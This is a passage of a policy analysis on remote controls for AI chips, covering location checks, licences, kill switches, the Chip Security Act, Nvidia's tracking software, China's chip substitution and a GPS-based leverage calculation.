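Suppose five governments hold keys. If a licence needs all five signatures, any one government can stop the chip, so the buyer faces up to five foreign off-switches instead of one. If it needs three, three governments must refuse together to stop it. If one signature is enough and the buyer's own government holds a key, no foreign government can stop the chip, but then the scheme restrains nobody. Proposals differ on how many signatures to require. One that Ansari describes would require approval from all or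 a majority of a set of governments.

| Design | Power | Cost | Readiness, according to Ansari | Who holds the keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | See | From under $1 million in all to $12.5 million a year | Near-term in software | Chip signs; CSET wants a certified third party to run the servers |
| Attestation | See | Largely built into the H100 | Near-term for commercial use; research needed for treaties | Chip signs with a key its maker fused in |
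| Operating licence | Refuse, then slow or stop | Development time of 18 months to four years | Research needed | Whoever issues licences |
| Embedded off-switch | Stop | About 0.5 per cent of the chip's transistors | Research needed | Regulators or treaty members |
| Shared control | Refuse or stop, jointly | No prototype to price | Speculative | Several governments |

Ansari's main objection to remote shutdown is that concentrating the authority creates "a single point of geopolitical leverage", which many states would find unacceptable. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which advocates of chip treaties often take as their model, inspects nuclear sites with the consent of its members and cannot switch off anyone's reactor. Shared control is the usual answer, but nobody has designed it in detail. For example, it is unclear what should happen when a signatory doesn't reply.

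Buyers would probably resent a switch, as the objection holds, though Ansari bases this on other policy papers, not on evidence about buyers. The navigation programmes suggest that such resentment is common but rarely leads states to build their own systems. Pakistan and NATO's members rely on military signals whose keys another state controls, and only a few states with rockets and money did more than complain.

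### The closest match to selective availability

Selective availability made GPS less accurate for anyone without a key but left it running. Of the proposed chip designs, the licence that slows a chip to 1 per cent is the most similar, because it also degrades the chip without shutting it off. GPS has no counterpart to a location check, because its receivers never report where they are.

The chip licence only partly resembles selective availability, and it is harsher in most of the ways it differs. Civilian GPS positions were at least five times less accurate than authorised ones, but a chip without a valid licence would lose 99 per cent of its speed. Ground stations could correct the degraded GPS signal, and nothing comparable would restore the chip's speed. Selective availability also treated all civilian users alike, while a licence issuer could renew Germany's licences and refuse India's.

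Using licences in that selective way would be closer to regional denial, the power that Washington developed to replace selective availability. So the evidence that most states lived with a blurred GPS signal is only limited reassurance about chip licences. It is more reassuring about location checks, which take nothing away from the owner.

### The Chip Security Act

Location verification is the only one of these designs close to becoming American law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a matching House bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the House bill on 26 March 2026 (HFAC, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026) by a vote of 42 to 0 (Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, *UNANIMOUS*).

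On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed and that congressional leaders could publish the text within days. The defence bill would also include two other bills, one barring sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and the other restricting foreign sales of chipmaking machines. Beijing denounced the package in July as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

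In June Huizenga offered a version for the House defence bill. Under that text, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the Commerce Department would have a year to require that every exported data-centre AI chip come with a way to verify that nobody has diverted it to a country of concern. Commerce could choose among several methods:

- regular audits at the customer's site
- regular assurances from an American-run company that keeps control of the chips
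- timing checks through a landmark server
- any other mechanism that Commerce finds convincing

Under the proposed Chip Security Act, a chip that failed a location check would keep working, though the final rule could require someone to report the failure to Commerce. Commerce could not order location checks that need hardware changes, and it could waive the whole requirement if it hurt American firms against foreign rivals. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would spend about $12 million on the bill by 2031, which suggests a modest programme of rules and checks.

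In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises the "periodic" audits because the bill does not require surprise visits, so a smuggler could move chips before the inspectors came. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, also finds the deadlines too long.

The bill would not order an off-switch, but it does not prohibit one either. Under the June text, nothing in the section may be construed to *direct* Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing means that a chip works only within a set area). Supporters and opponents both tend to overstate what the bill does about off-switches. The CAIS Action Fund, for example, writes that it "explicitly forbids" them.

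Other parts of the same text leave some room for a kill switch. One clause preserves Commerce's powers under other laws. Another requires Commerce to study stronger mechanisms, including methods of preventing unauthorised use, within two years and then annually for three more, and allows it to mandate them up to two years after each study. If the bill became law in December 2026, the last deadline for mandating them would fall at the end of 2033. Courts might well read the kill-switch clause as a sign that Congress did not want a kill switch in the stronger mechanisms either. The wording leaves buyers uncertain, and the final defence bill may change it.

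### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Before Congress acted, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, so the rule does not cover every foreign cloud provider. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the software is free. Nvidia gave no starting date, according to Voltgrid News.

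The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. It uses server-reported data and signal delays to judge whether they are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026) reports that inspectors will also visit sites. Nvidia had earlier made joining the monitoring programme a condition of official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Faisal adds that the software can track processors for American government audits, so Washington may get much of what the Act would require through the seller.

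CSET wanted a certified third party to run the checking system, partly to avoid conflicts of interest. Under Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia supplies the software that checks on the chips it makes and sells.

The announcement also weakens the argument that location checks may be impossible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the Act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. According to Newsroom America, Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately answered "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diverted chips, but at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 he acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

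### Whether location checks lead to shutdown

Supporters of location checks argue that tracking a chip is separate from disabling it. Transformer points out that a timing check works without any means of stopping the chip and reveals neither the chip's exact position nor the customer's data. An audit by a visiting inspector involves no new technology, and the Act does not require an off-switch.

Opponents reply that foreign customers will not trust the distinction between tracking a chip and disabling it. China treated the two as one threat when it accused Nvidia over its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips could be tracked or disabled. According to Transformer, Nvidia sees tracking and hidden access as the same commercial problem, because either could make foreign buyers lose confidence in it. If governments came to distrust tracked chips, they might turn to Huawei even though its chips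 are worse. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a tracking mandate does not fit how companies build, deploy and move chips.

A location check already needs a secret key in the chip, a regular exchange with a remote server and someone to decide whether the answer is acceptable. Technically, region locking adds only the rule that a chip stops if its answer is unacceptable. The opponents' worry is therefore reasonable, but the similarity does not show that Washington would add the rule. It would have to want to, and customers would have to install software that allowed it.

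Buyers can test whether a chip needs a licence instead of relying only on promises, because a chip that needs one stops when it cannot renew it. An owner can disconnect a few chips from the network, keep them working and see whether they slow down or stop after some weeks. A chip that keeps running needs no regular permission, and no remote command can reach it while it stays disconnected. The result applies only to the software installed at the time, so an owner would have to repeat the test after each update from the supplier. Most owners must install these updates to get security fixes.

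## How buyers of AI chips have responded so far

No AI chip on sale is known to stop working when a foreign government withholds permission, so buyers have had only proposals, rumours and ordinary export controls to react to. China has reacted most strongly, but American sales bans have also hurt it most, so it is hard to tell how much of its reaction comes from concern about off-switches.

### China started before anyone proposed a switch

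China's government set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014. Huawei announced its Ascend AI chips in 2018. American researchers published the first detailed designs for controls inside AI chips only in 2023 and 2024.

| Date | Chinese chip effort | American sales restrictions | Switches and tracking in AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | State fund, first round of about 139 billion yuan | | |
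| 2018 | Huawei announces Ascend | | |
| 2019 | Ascend 910 on sale; second round of about 204 billion yuan | Huawei put on the Entity List | |
| October 2022 | | Controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment | |
| 2023–24 | | | Researchers publish designs |
| May 2024 | Third round of 344 billion yuan | | |
| May 2025 | | | Chip Security Act introduced |
| July 2025 | | Washington lets Nvidia sell the H20 again | Chinese regulator summons Nvidia |

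The fund's second and third rounds were each larger than the one before, and each followed a major American sales restriction. The third round came 14 months before the regulator accused Nvidia of hiding a shutdown feature. The first test, which compares dates, therefore rules out the off-switch as the origin of China's programme.

In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed how American intelligence agencies exploited American technology companies. The revelations made Chinese officials distrust foreign hardware, and China's chip fund followed a year later. A defender of the claim could cite this as early evidence of the fear, but the revelations were about spying. The government guideline behind the fund describes chips as a strategic industry that supports the economy and national security, and does not discuss remote shutdown.

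### The H20 episode

Nvidia designed the H20 to be weak enough to sell in China under American export rules. The US government blocked its sale there in April 2025, then reversed the decision in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia's representatives to explain what the agency called "backdoor safety risks" in the chip (Fortune, 2025).

The regulator gave two grounds for summoning Nvidia, according to the translated notice in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and "remote shutdown" were already mature. heise's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* links the lawmakers' call to the bipartisan bill of May 2025. The regulator named none of the experts and described no flaw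 found in an H20. Its claim that remote shutdown was mature also went beyond what the engineering supports, since Ansari rated it as still needing research in 2026.

Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Days later it published a longer denial in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia also used the denial to lobby Washington against requiring such features. It pointed out that its processors run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as AI data centres.

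Chen points out in *For Nvidia* that the summons came just after Chinese and American officials held trade talks in Stockholm, and two weeks after Washington allowed H20 sales again. If the regulator's main concern had been a hidden switch, it had good reason to act earlier, because Chinese firms had been installing H20s since 2024. The timing fits better with a government that wanted to slow new purchases of the chip or gain leverage. It does not prove either motive, since the American bill was also new and could have prompted the summons.

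Chinese officials then urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government and security work, Bloomberg reported in August 2025. They also asked the largest internet companies to justify their orders. According to the Financial Times, some of these officials were offended when the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Washington wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. If that remark influenced the guidance, officials were worried about dependence on American supply, which chips create whether or not they have an off-switch.

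In September the regulator reportedly told large firms to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October. In November Reuters reported that Beijing had ordered state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any installed foreign chips, while officials would decide case by case on those further along.

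### The H200

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip that had been barred from China. The next month the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, began reviewing applications for such sales individually instead of presuming it would refuse them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales could not reduce the supply to American customers, Chinese buyers needed compliance and screening procedures, and the chips had to pass independent tests in the United States. Washington also charged a 25 per cent tariff on chips that passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

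Companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips, and by May 2026 BIS had approved more than 879,000 from Nvidia and its rival AMD. The records list all the approved chips as "Approved, not shipped". Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said the same month that Nvidia had earned no revenue from the H200 in China and did not know whether Beijing would let the chip in.

In July 2026 Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200 chips if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a shortage of chips for training models "temporarily" and still aimed at self-sufficiency. Days later an American official told Congress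 that only a very small quantity had arrived, Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). The first deliveries came in August. Each buyer's American licence covered up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

By early November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that on 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation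 to China in the previous quarter and was no longer shipping them, but did not say why.

These figures are hard to reconcile. At roughly $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 H200s, which fits the reported deliveries. The 600,000 in Hong Kong would be worth about $18 billion. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales, or they reached Hong Kong through other sellers, or Reuters' two sources overstated the number.

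Chinese companies want the chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times its price a year earlier. Beijing is therefore holding back its own firms, as Clayton and colleagues' model predicts.

### What China makes at home

In the first half of 2026 Nvidia had 34 per cent of China's market for data-centre AI chips and Huawei had 28 per cent, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from a little over 300,000 to 572,000. Alibaba's chip unit had 7 per cent of the market, Cambricon 5 per cent, Baidu's Kunlun 4 per cent and Hygon 3 per cent.

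Nvidia lost about 530,000 sales in a year, and Huawei gained at most 270,000. Other Chinese makers took some of the rest, since nine of the 11 that IDC tracks increased their shipments. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) puts the combined Chinese share above half.

Nvidia's 34 per cent is surprising, because its then chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that "in China, we have now dropped to zero", as quoted by Tom's Hardware. IDC does not say which Nvidia products it counted. Since the H20 was discouraged and few H200s were arriving, many of the 678,000 chips were probably weaker models that need no licence, or had reached China through intermediaries.

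Counting chips also makes the Chinese industry look stronger than it is, because a Chinese chip does less work. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Their combined computing power equals that of 880,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100s. Huawei's share of Nvidia's output is

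$$\frac{880{,}000}{23{,}000{,}000}\approx 3.8\%$$

Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as many calculations a second as an H100. Huawei makes up some of the difference by connecting 384 chips into one system, while a comparable Nvidia system has 72. But Huawei's software is less mature, so the gap is probably wider in practice than on paper.

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, gets far fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from the start of production to the finished processor, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. Capacity has still grown. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck by the end of that year and would be able to make 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026.

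High-bandwidth memory has taken its place as the main constraint, according to Epoch AI. This is memory built in stacks beside the processor to feed it data quickly, and China is only beginning to make it in quantity. Epoch AI breaks down the 1.5 million Ascends of 2026 by where their memory comes from:

- 750,000 use slower memory, probably Chinese.
- 430,000 use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier.
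- 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.
- 80,000 use newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory.

About a third of the year's output therefore depends on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Many of Huawei's 2025 chips also contained processors made by TSMC, much as India's navigation satellites carried Swiss clocks.

The output is still higher than Huawei seems to have planned. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported a target of up to 1.6 million dies for 2026. A die is a single piece of silicon, and Huawei's main AI chips contain two, so that would be about 800,000 chips. If both figures are right, Huawei is making nearly twice as many chips as it planned a year earlier, partly by using the slower memory.

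American sales bans have both handed Huawei customers and kept the best chipmaking machines and memory out of China.

### Cutting off rented chips

Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. A BIS rule limiting this took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop firms from using remote computing to get round existing restrictions.

Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. The measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of calculations a second, by the number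 of binary digits in each. An H200 does about 989 trillion 16-digit calculations a second, so the threshold corresponds to

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{989\times 16}\approx 758$$

The limit, counted in H200s, is small compared with a single large data centre, which can hold hundreds of thousands of chips. An operator cannot avoid it by splitting the work among linked sites. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner transfers them or changes their use.

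Data centres that already serve such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The rule therefore goes beyond a sales ban, because a Chinese company may lose computing it already uses. It acts as an off-switch without special hardware, because operators fear losing future supplies. A location check such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence would not catch these customers, because a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese firm rents is where its owner says it is.

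The rule may become a useful test of how Chinese firms respond to losing a service, but two weeks is too short to see any effect. Even later, a rise in Ascend purchases will be hard to interpret, because Congress may bar sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips at about the same time.

### Separating the switch from the sales bans

Beijing kept out American chips even when Washington was willing to sell them, so the current American ban cannot be the only reason for its policy. Its officials may fear a future ban, a hidden switch, or damage to Chinese chipmakers from imports. Accounts of the H200 delays mention concern for the chip industry and cybersecurity, and most also mention dependence on American technology in general.

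As a condition of purchase, Beijing requires most of the H200s that Chinese firms may use to stay outside the mainland. Washington can cut off a chip in a foreign data centre more easily than one in Shanghai, as the November rule shows. The condition therefore makes more sense if Beijing wants to keep American chips out of its home market, or away from sensitive Chinese data, than if its main fear is remote shutdown.

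Beijing has also told firms to use Chinese chips first for inference (running finished models) and to keep American chips for training new models. This could be a precaution against an off-switch, because cutting off a service's users is worse than delaying a training run. But inference is also easier to do on weak chips, so a government that didn't fear a switch would probably divide the work the same way.

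ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, at a total list price of over $35 billion. Nvidia could presumably hide a switch in these cards as easily as in an H200. If Beijing allows them in, it is hard to argue that a switch is what it fears most. If Beijing blocks them, that would be somewhat better evidence that it fears a switch, though protecting Huawei would also explain the decision.

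China's order on state-funded data centres is more consistent with fear of a foreign shutdown. Governments are the most likely targets of a shutdown, and Beijing even had some installed chips removed. But the order would also have given Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers, which is the usual aim of such orders.

Fear of a foreign off-switch has probably played a small part in China's effort to build its own AI chips, mainly by giving officials a public reason for restrictions they already wanted. Sales bans explain much more of the effort, especially the rapid growth of Huawei's output, and China planned to build a chip industry before either became a concern. The fear might matter more if a real switch existed. No Chinese firm has ever had a chip stop on orders from Washington, and one confirmed case would be much stronger evidence of the risk than a regulator's notice.

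### Other buyers are still buying American

Other governments have the same supplier and could fear the same off-switch. Nearly all of them have programmes to make chips and also buy American AI chips.

| Buyer | Home programme | Main reasons given | American AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Chips Act, in force since 2023, with a target of €43 billion in investment | Shortages; a larger share of world production | JUPITER, its largest supercomputer, uses about 24,000 Nvidia chips |
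| India | 760 billion rupees for chip manufacturing since 2021 | Local industry and self-reliance | Government subsidises access to more than 30,000 AI processors, mostly Nvidia |
| South Korea | Support for AI chip start-ups such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI | Exports; cheaper and more efficient chips | Deal announced in 2025 for more than 260,000 Nvidia chips |
| Japan | Rapidus, a state-backed chipmaker founded in 2022 | Secure supply; reviving the industry | Government subsidises firms that buy Nvidia chips |
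| UAE and Saudi Arabia | No large programme to make AI chips | | Washington authorised up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips for a company in each country in 2025 |

None of these chip programmes began as a response to remote disablement. The European Commission came closest to citing it as a reason when Virkkunen mentioned kill switches in June 2026, but she was talking about technology in general, almost three years after the Chips Act took effect. The Act was a response to shortages that began during the pandemic, when carmakers could not get simple chips.

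The home programmes would also give little protection against an off-switch in the near future. Rapidus and most of the factories that Europe and India are paying for will make chips to other companies' designs, so an American processor made in Hokkaido or Gujarat could still contain an American off-switch. To protect itself, a country would need a competitive chip design, software for it and a factory to make it. Outside the United States, only China has all three, though its versions are weaker. South Korea has some of them, and it also has leverage because Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the memory in American AI chips.

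Unlike China, the Gulf states have accepted more American control to get chips. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, gave up Chinese equipment and accepted American reporting requirements to secure its access to American chips. The UAE is small and rich but has no chip industry, so it could get the best chips only by accepting these terms. The November 2026 rule has since restored licence requirements for a group of countries that includes both Gulf states. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers there.

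India, perhaps the most telling case, had reason to worry about foreign suppliers after Microsoft cut off services to the Indian refiner Nayara Energy in July 2025. It had already built a navigation system under its own control. Its government has talked of designing an Indian AI processor within a few years, but India has kept buying American ones because its universities and start-ups need computing power now.

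The fourth test gives much the same result for chips as for satellites. Many states depend on American AI chips, but only China has built a substitute on a large scale. China differs from the others in its rivalry with Washington, its industrial base and its experience of sales bans, and the comparison cannot show which of these mattered most. The possibility of an off-switch has not been enough to make the other states do the same. Their governments may not believe in the threat yet, since no supplier has built a shutdown feature into an AI chip that they own.

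## How long the leverage would last

The American switch in GPS, a deliberate error in the civilian signal, lasted from 1990 to 2000 and ended before any foreign system could replace GPS. Porteous and Kaplan (2026), in *GPS and the Limits of Control*, trace its end mainly to pressures inside the United States. By 1994 American forces were using tens of thousands of civilian receivers, so the error was hurting American soldiers. A market analysis that year estimated that GPS receivers and systems would earn $42 billion over the next decade if the error stayed and $64 billion if it were removed. In 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration signed a $475 million contract for a network of stations to correct the error, which another part of the government was still adding.

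A supplier can therefore lose leverage before anyone builds a substitute, because users find ways round the switch and the supplier's own side tires of the cost. With AI chips, the main way round is to need fewer of them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. A finished model can also run on only a few chips. Leverage over any particular level of AI therefore shrinks even if the buyer never makes a chip. Leverage over the newest models can last longer, because they need the largest clusters.

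### What carries over from navigation

GPS is free to use, while AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. RAND noted that a rival to GPS could hardly recover its costs against a free signal. A local chipmaker can hope to recover its costs, since every foreign chip its government keeps out is a possible sale. So governments have a stronger commercial reason to build chips than they had to build satellites, and they spend more on it. China planned to spend 60 billion yuan on BeiDou by 2020, while the three rounds of its chip fund total 687 billion yuan, more than 11 times as much.

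It was also easier for China to catch up in satellite navigation because, as Porteous and Kaplan note, GPS stayed largely the same for more than a decade. A chip programme that takes 12 years, by contrast, has to match the chips that the leaders will be making when it ends. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a company that competes with Chinese AI developers, cites an analysis that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. If that is right, Huawei could fall further behind even while its output grows.

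Chips become outdated so quickly that a stockpile cannot protect a buyer for long, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. But frequent replacement also gives the buyer a chance to change supplier every few years. An air force that relies on GPS has no such chance if its weapons take decades to replace.

Changing suppliers is much harder with chips than with satellite navigation. A navigation receiver can use satellites from several countries at once, but a company that leaves Nvidia may have to rewrite its software and retrain its engineers, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. That obstacle could shrink quickly if AI takes over most programming, including translating software from one maker's chips to another's.

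To build a navigation system, a state needs rockets, good atomic clocks and, for global coverage, roughly $10 billion. The barriers in chipmaking are higher. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation*, each of the sensitive items that the Nuclear Suppliers Group watches has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Barnett adds that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature.

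However, those few companies are not all American. The US government owned every part of GPS, but a switch in AI chips would depend on American designers whose chips are made in Taiwan, with memory from South Korea and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. If those countries came to dislike the switch, they could help others build chips without it.

The history of satellite navigation is therefore a better guide to which states will try to replace foreign chips than to how long they will take. Most states that depended on GPS never built an alternative, and states are probably even less likely to build their own chips, which are harder to make. A state new to chipmaking would probably need longer than the 12 to 26 years that the navigation programmes took.

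### A leverage calculation

Suppose a buyer depends on foreign chips for 70 per cent of its computing, and the share falls by 10 percentage points a year as its own industry grows. It reaches zero after seven years. To measure the supplier's total leverage, add up the share over time. The unit is a dependency-year, which is one year of complete dependence or two years of half dependence. On a graph the falling share forms a triangle, so the total is half the height times the length:

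$$\frac{1}{2}\times0.7\times\frac{0.7}{0.1}=\frac{0.7^2}{0.2}=2.45$$

If an off-switch in the chips alarms the buyer into cutting the share by 15 points a year, the total drops from 2.45 to 1.63 (0.7² ÷ 0.3). The switch must then make each year's leverage at least 1.5 times as strong (2.45 ÷ 1.63) to make up for the loss.

That figure is simply 15 divided by 10. If leverage depends on the share *s* through some function *f*, and the share falls at a steady rate *r* from its starting point *s*₀, the total is

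$$\frac{1}{r}\int_0^{s_0} f(s)\,ds$$

The integral is the same with and without the switch, so only the two rates matter. The answer does not depend on whether the buyer starts at 70 per cent or 40. It also stays the same if leverage shrinks faster than the share does, as Clayton and colleagues' formula implies. Other assumptions do change the answer.

| Assumption | Total without switch | Total with switch | How many times stronger the switch must make leverage |
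|---|---|---|---|
| Share falls 10 points a year, or 15 with the switch | 2.45 | 1.63 | 1.5 |
| Switch adds only 2 points a year | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.2 |
| Buyer's extra effort takes three years to show | 2.45 | 2.18 | 1.1 |
| Supplier cares only about the next three years | 1.65 | 1.43 | 1.2 |
| Share was falling 2 points a year, and falls 7 with the switch | 12.25 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

An off-switch would shorten the supplier's leverage most over a buyer that was making little effort to replace its chips, such as an ally with no serious chip programme. But the table is based on the assumption that the switch would make such a buyer determined to build its own, and this rarely happened in satellite navigation. It is hard to name a case other than Galileo, whose planners wrote down their fear of losing access to GPS.

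In the earlier example, a one-year switch-off did ten times the damage of a one-year sales ban, and a five-year switch-off did twice the damage of a five-year ban. Both ratios are above 1.5, so the switch would be a net gain for the supplier against a buyer that was already leaving. Against the reluctant leaver, only the one-year threat would be strong enough. The supplier would also lose 0.82 dependency-years of sales (2.45 minus 1.63), or about $16 billion if the buyer spends $20 billion a year on computing.

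All this assumes that the switch works from the first day. Ansari cites an estimate that an embedded off-switch begun in January 2027 would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A buyer that started cutting its dependency by 15 percentage points a year when it heard the news would no longer depend on the supplier by September 2031. The supplier would have driven the buyer away and gained little more than some control over the first chips to carry the switch. Even a buyer that cut only 10 points a year would be down to 15 per cent by mid-2032, with only 0.11 of its 2.45 dependency-years left. Petrie's weaker firmware version would arrive sooner.

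### Whether a few years would be enough

Supporters of chip controls can reply that the leverage need not last, because the most dangerous years may come soon. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, forecasts when AI companies will develop what it calls the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than do without it. Based on how closely events have followed its earlier scenario, the group expects this AI in mid-2027, or early 2028 on a slower reading. One of its forecasters, who allows more for unknown obstacles, gives a 60 per cent chance by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

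The worry about the Automated Coder is that it would speed up AI research and lead to much more capable systems, so the moment of greatest danger would come later. Anthropic expects what it calls transformative AI to arrive by 2028. The company has an interest in tighter controls on its Chinese rivals, but its forecast fits the earlier of the AI Futures Project's dates.

The navigation programmes were very slow compared with these dates. The quickest took about 12 years from approval to service, so a state that reacted to a switch in 2027 and worked as fast would finish around 2039. If China's chip industry moved at BeiDou's pace from the creation of the 2014 fund, it would reach the equivalent of regional service in 2032 and of global service in 2040. This is only a loose comparison, because making chips is a different task, but it suggests that a substitute would arrive after the years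 that worry Anthropic most.

Some also argue that a short period of leverage can have lasting effects. Anthropic argues that a lead in computing compounds, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods. It wants the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that the contest with China is "just about the hardware, and it's for this window".

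Porteous and Kaplan draw a similar lesson from GPS. They do not count selective availability as a failure, because it lasted long enough for the Pentagon to develop regional denial and begin work on a better military signal. Governments could likewise use a few years of leverage over chips to obtain something more durable. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes an agreement under which states would get advanced chips in return for accepting safety rules and monitoring.

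Barnett argues for early action without relying on a date. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will be the first that governments cannot contain, so a government that waits for a clear warning may get it too late. Barnett therefore recommends building location checks into the next generation of chips, so that a chip works only if it proves where it is, and keeping chipmaking concentrated in a few countries.

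These arguments support some measures much better than others. Sales bans and cut-offs of rented computing are effective now, and sellers can add location checks to existing chips through software. But an embedded switch that becomes widespread in 2032 would come too late for a danger that peaks in 2028. It would be useful only if the danger came later or lasted a long time, and then foreign chipmakers would also have time to catch up.

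In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Leverage over chips would have to last another 13 years to enforce that delay. The buyer in the calculation would be free of foreign chips by 2034 even if an off-switch had never alarmed it, and if China built its own chip industry at the pace it built BeiDou, it would finish in 2040.

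The opposing case is that the danger would outlast the leverage. A system that is dangerous in 2028 will still be dangerous in 2035, when it will be far cheaper to train. By then, the supplier's switch might have helped create a foreign industry whose chips the supplier could neither track nor stop. Ansari stresses that all governance through chips depends on only a few companies making them, and warns that governments could be left with proposals they can no longer carry out. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls speed up the rival's own inventions, while very loose ones let smuggling continue.

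Anthropic replies that little evidence suggests China will soon challenge the American lead. Even so, Huawei's shipments have grown rapidly under the bans.

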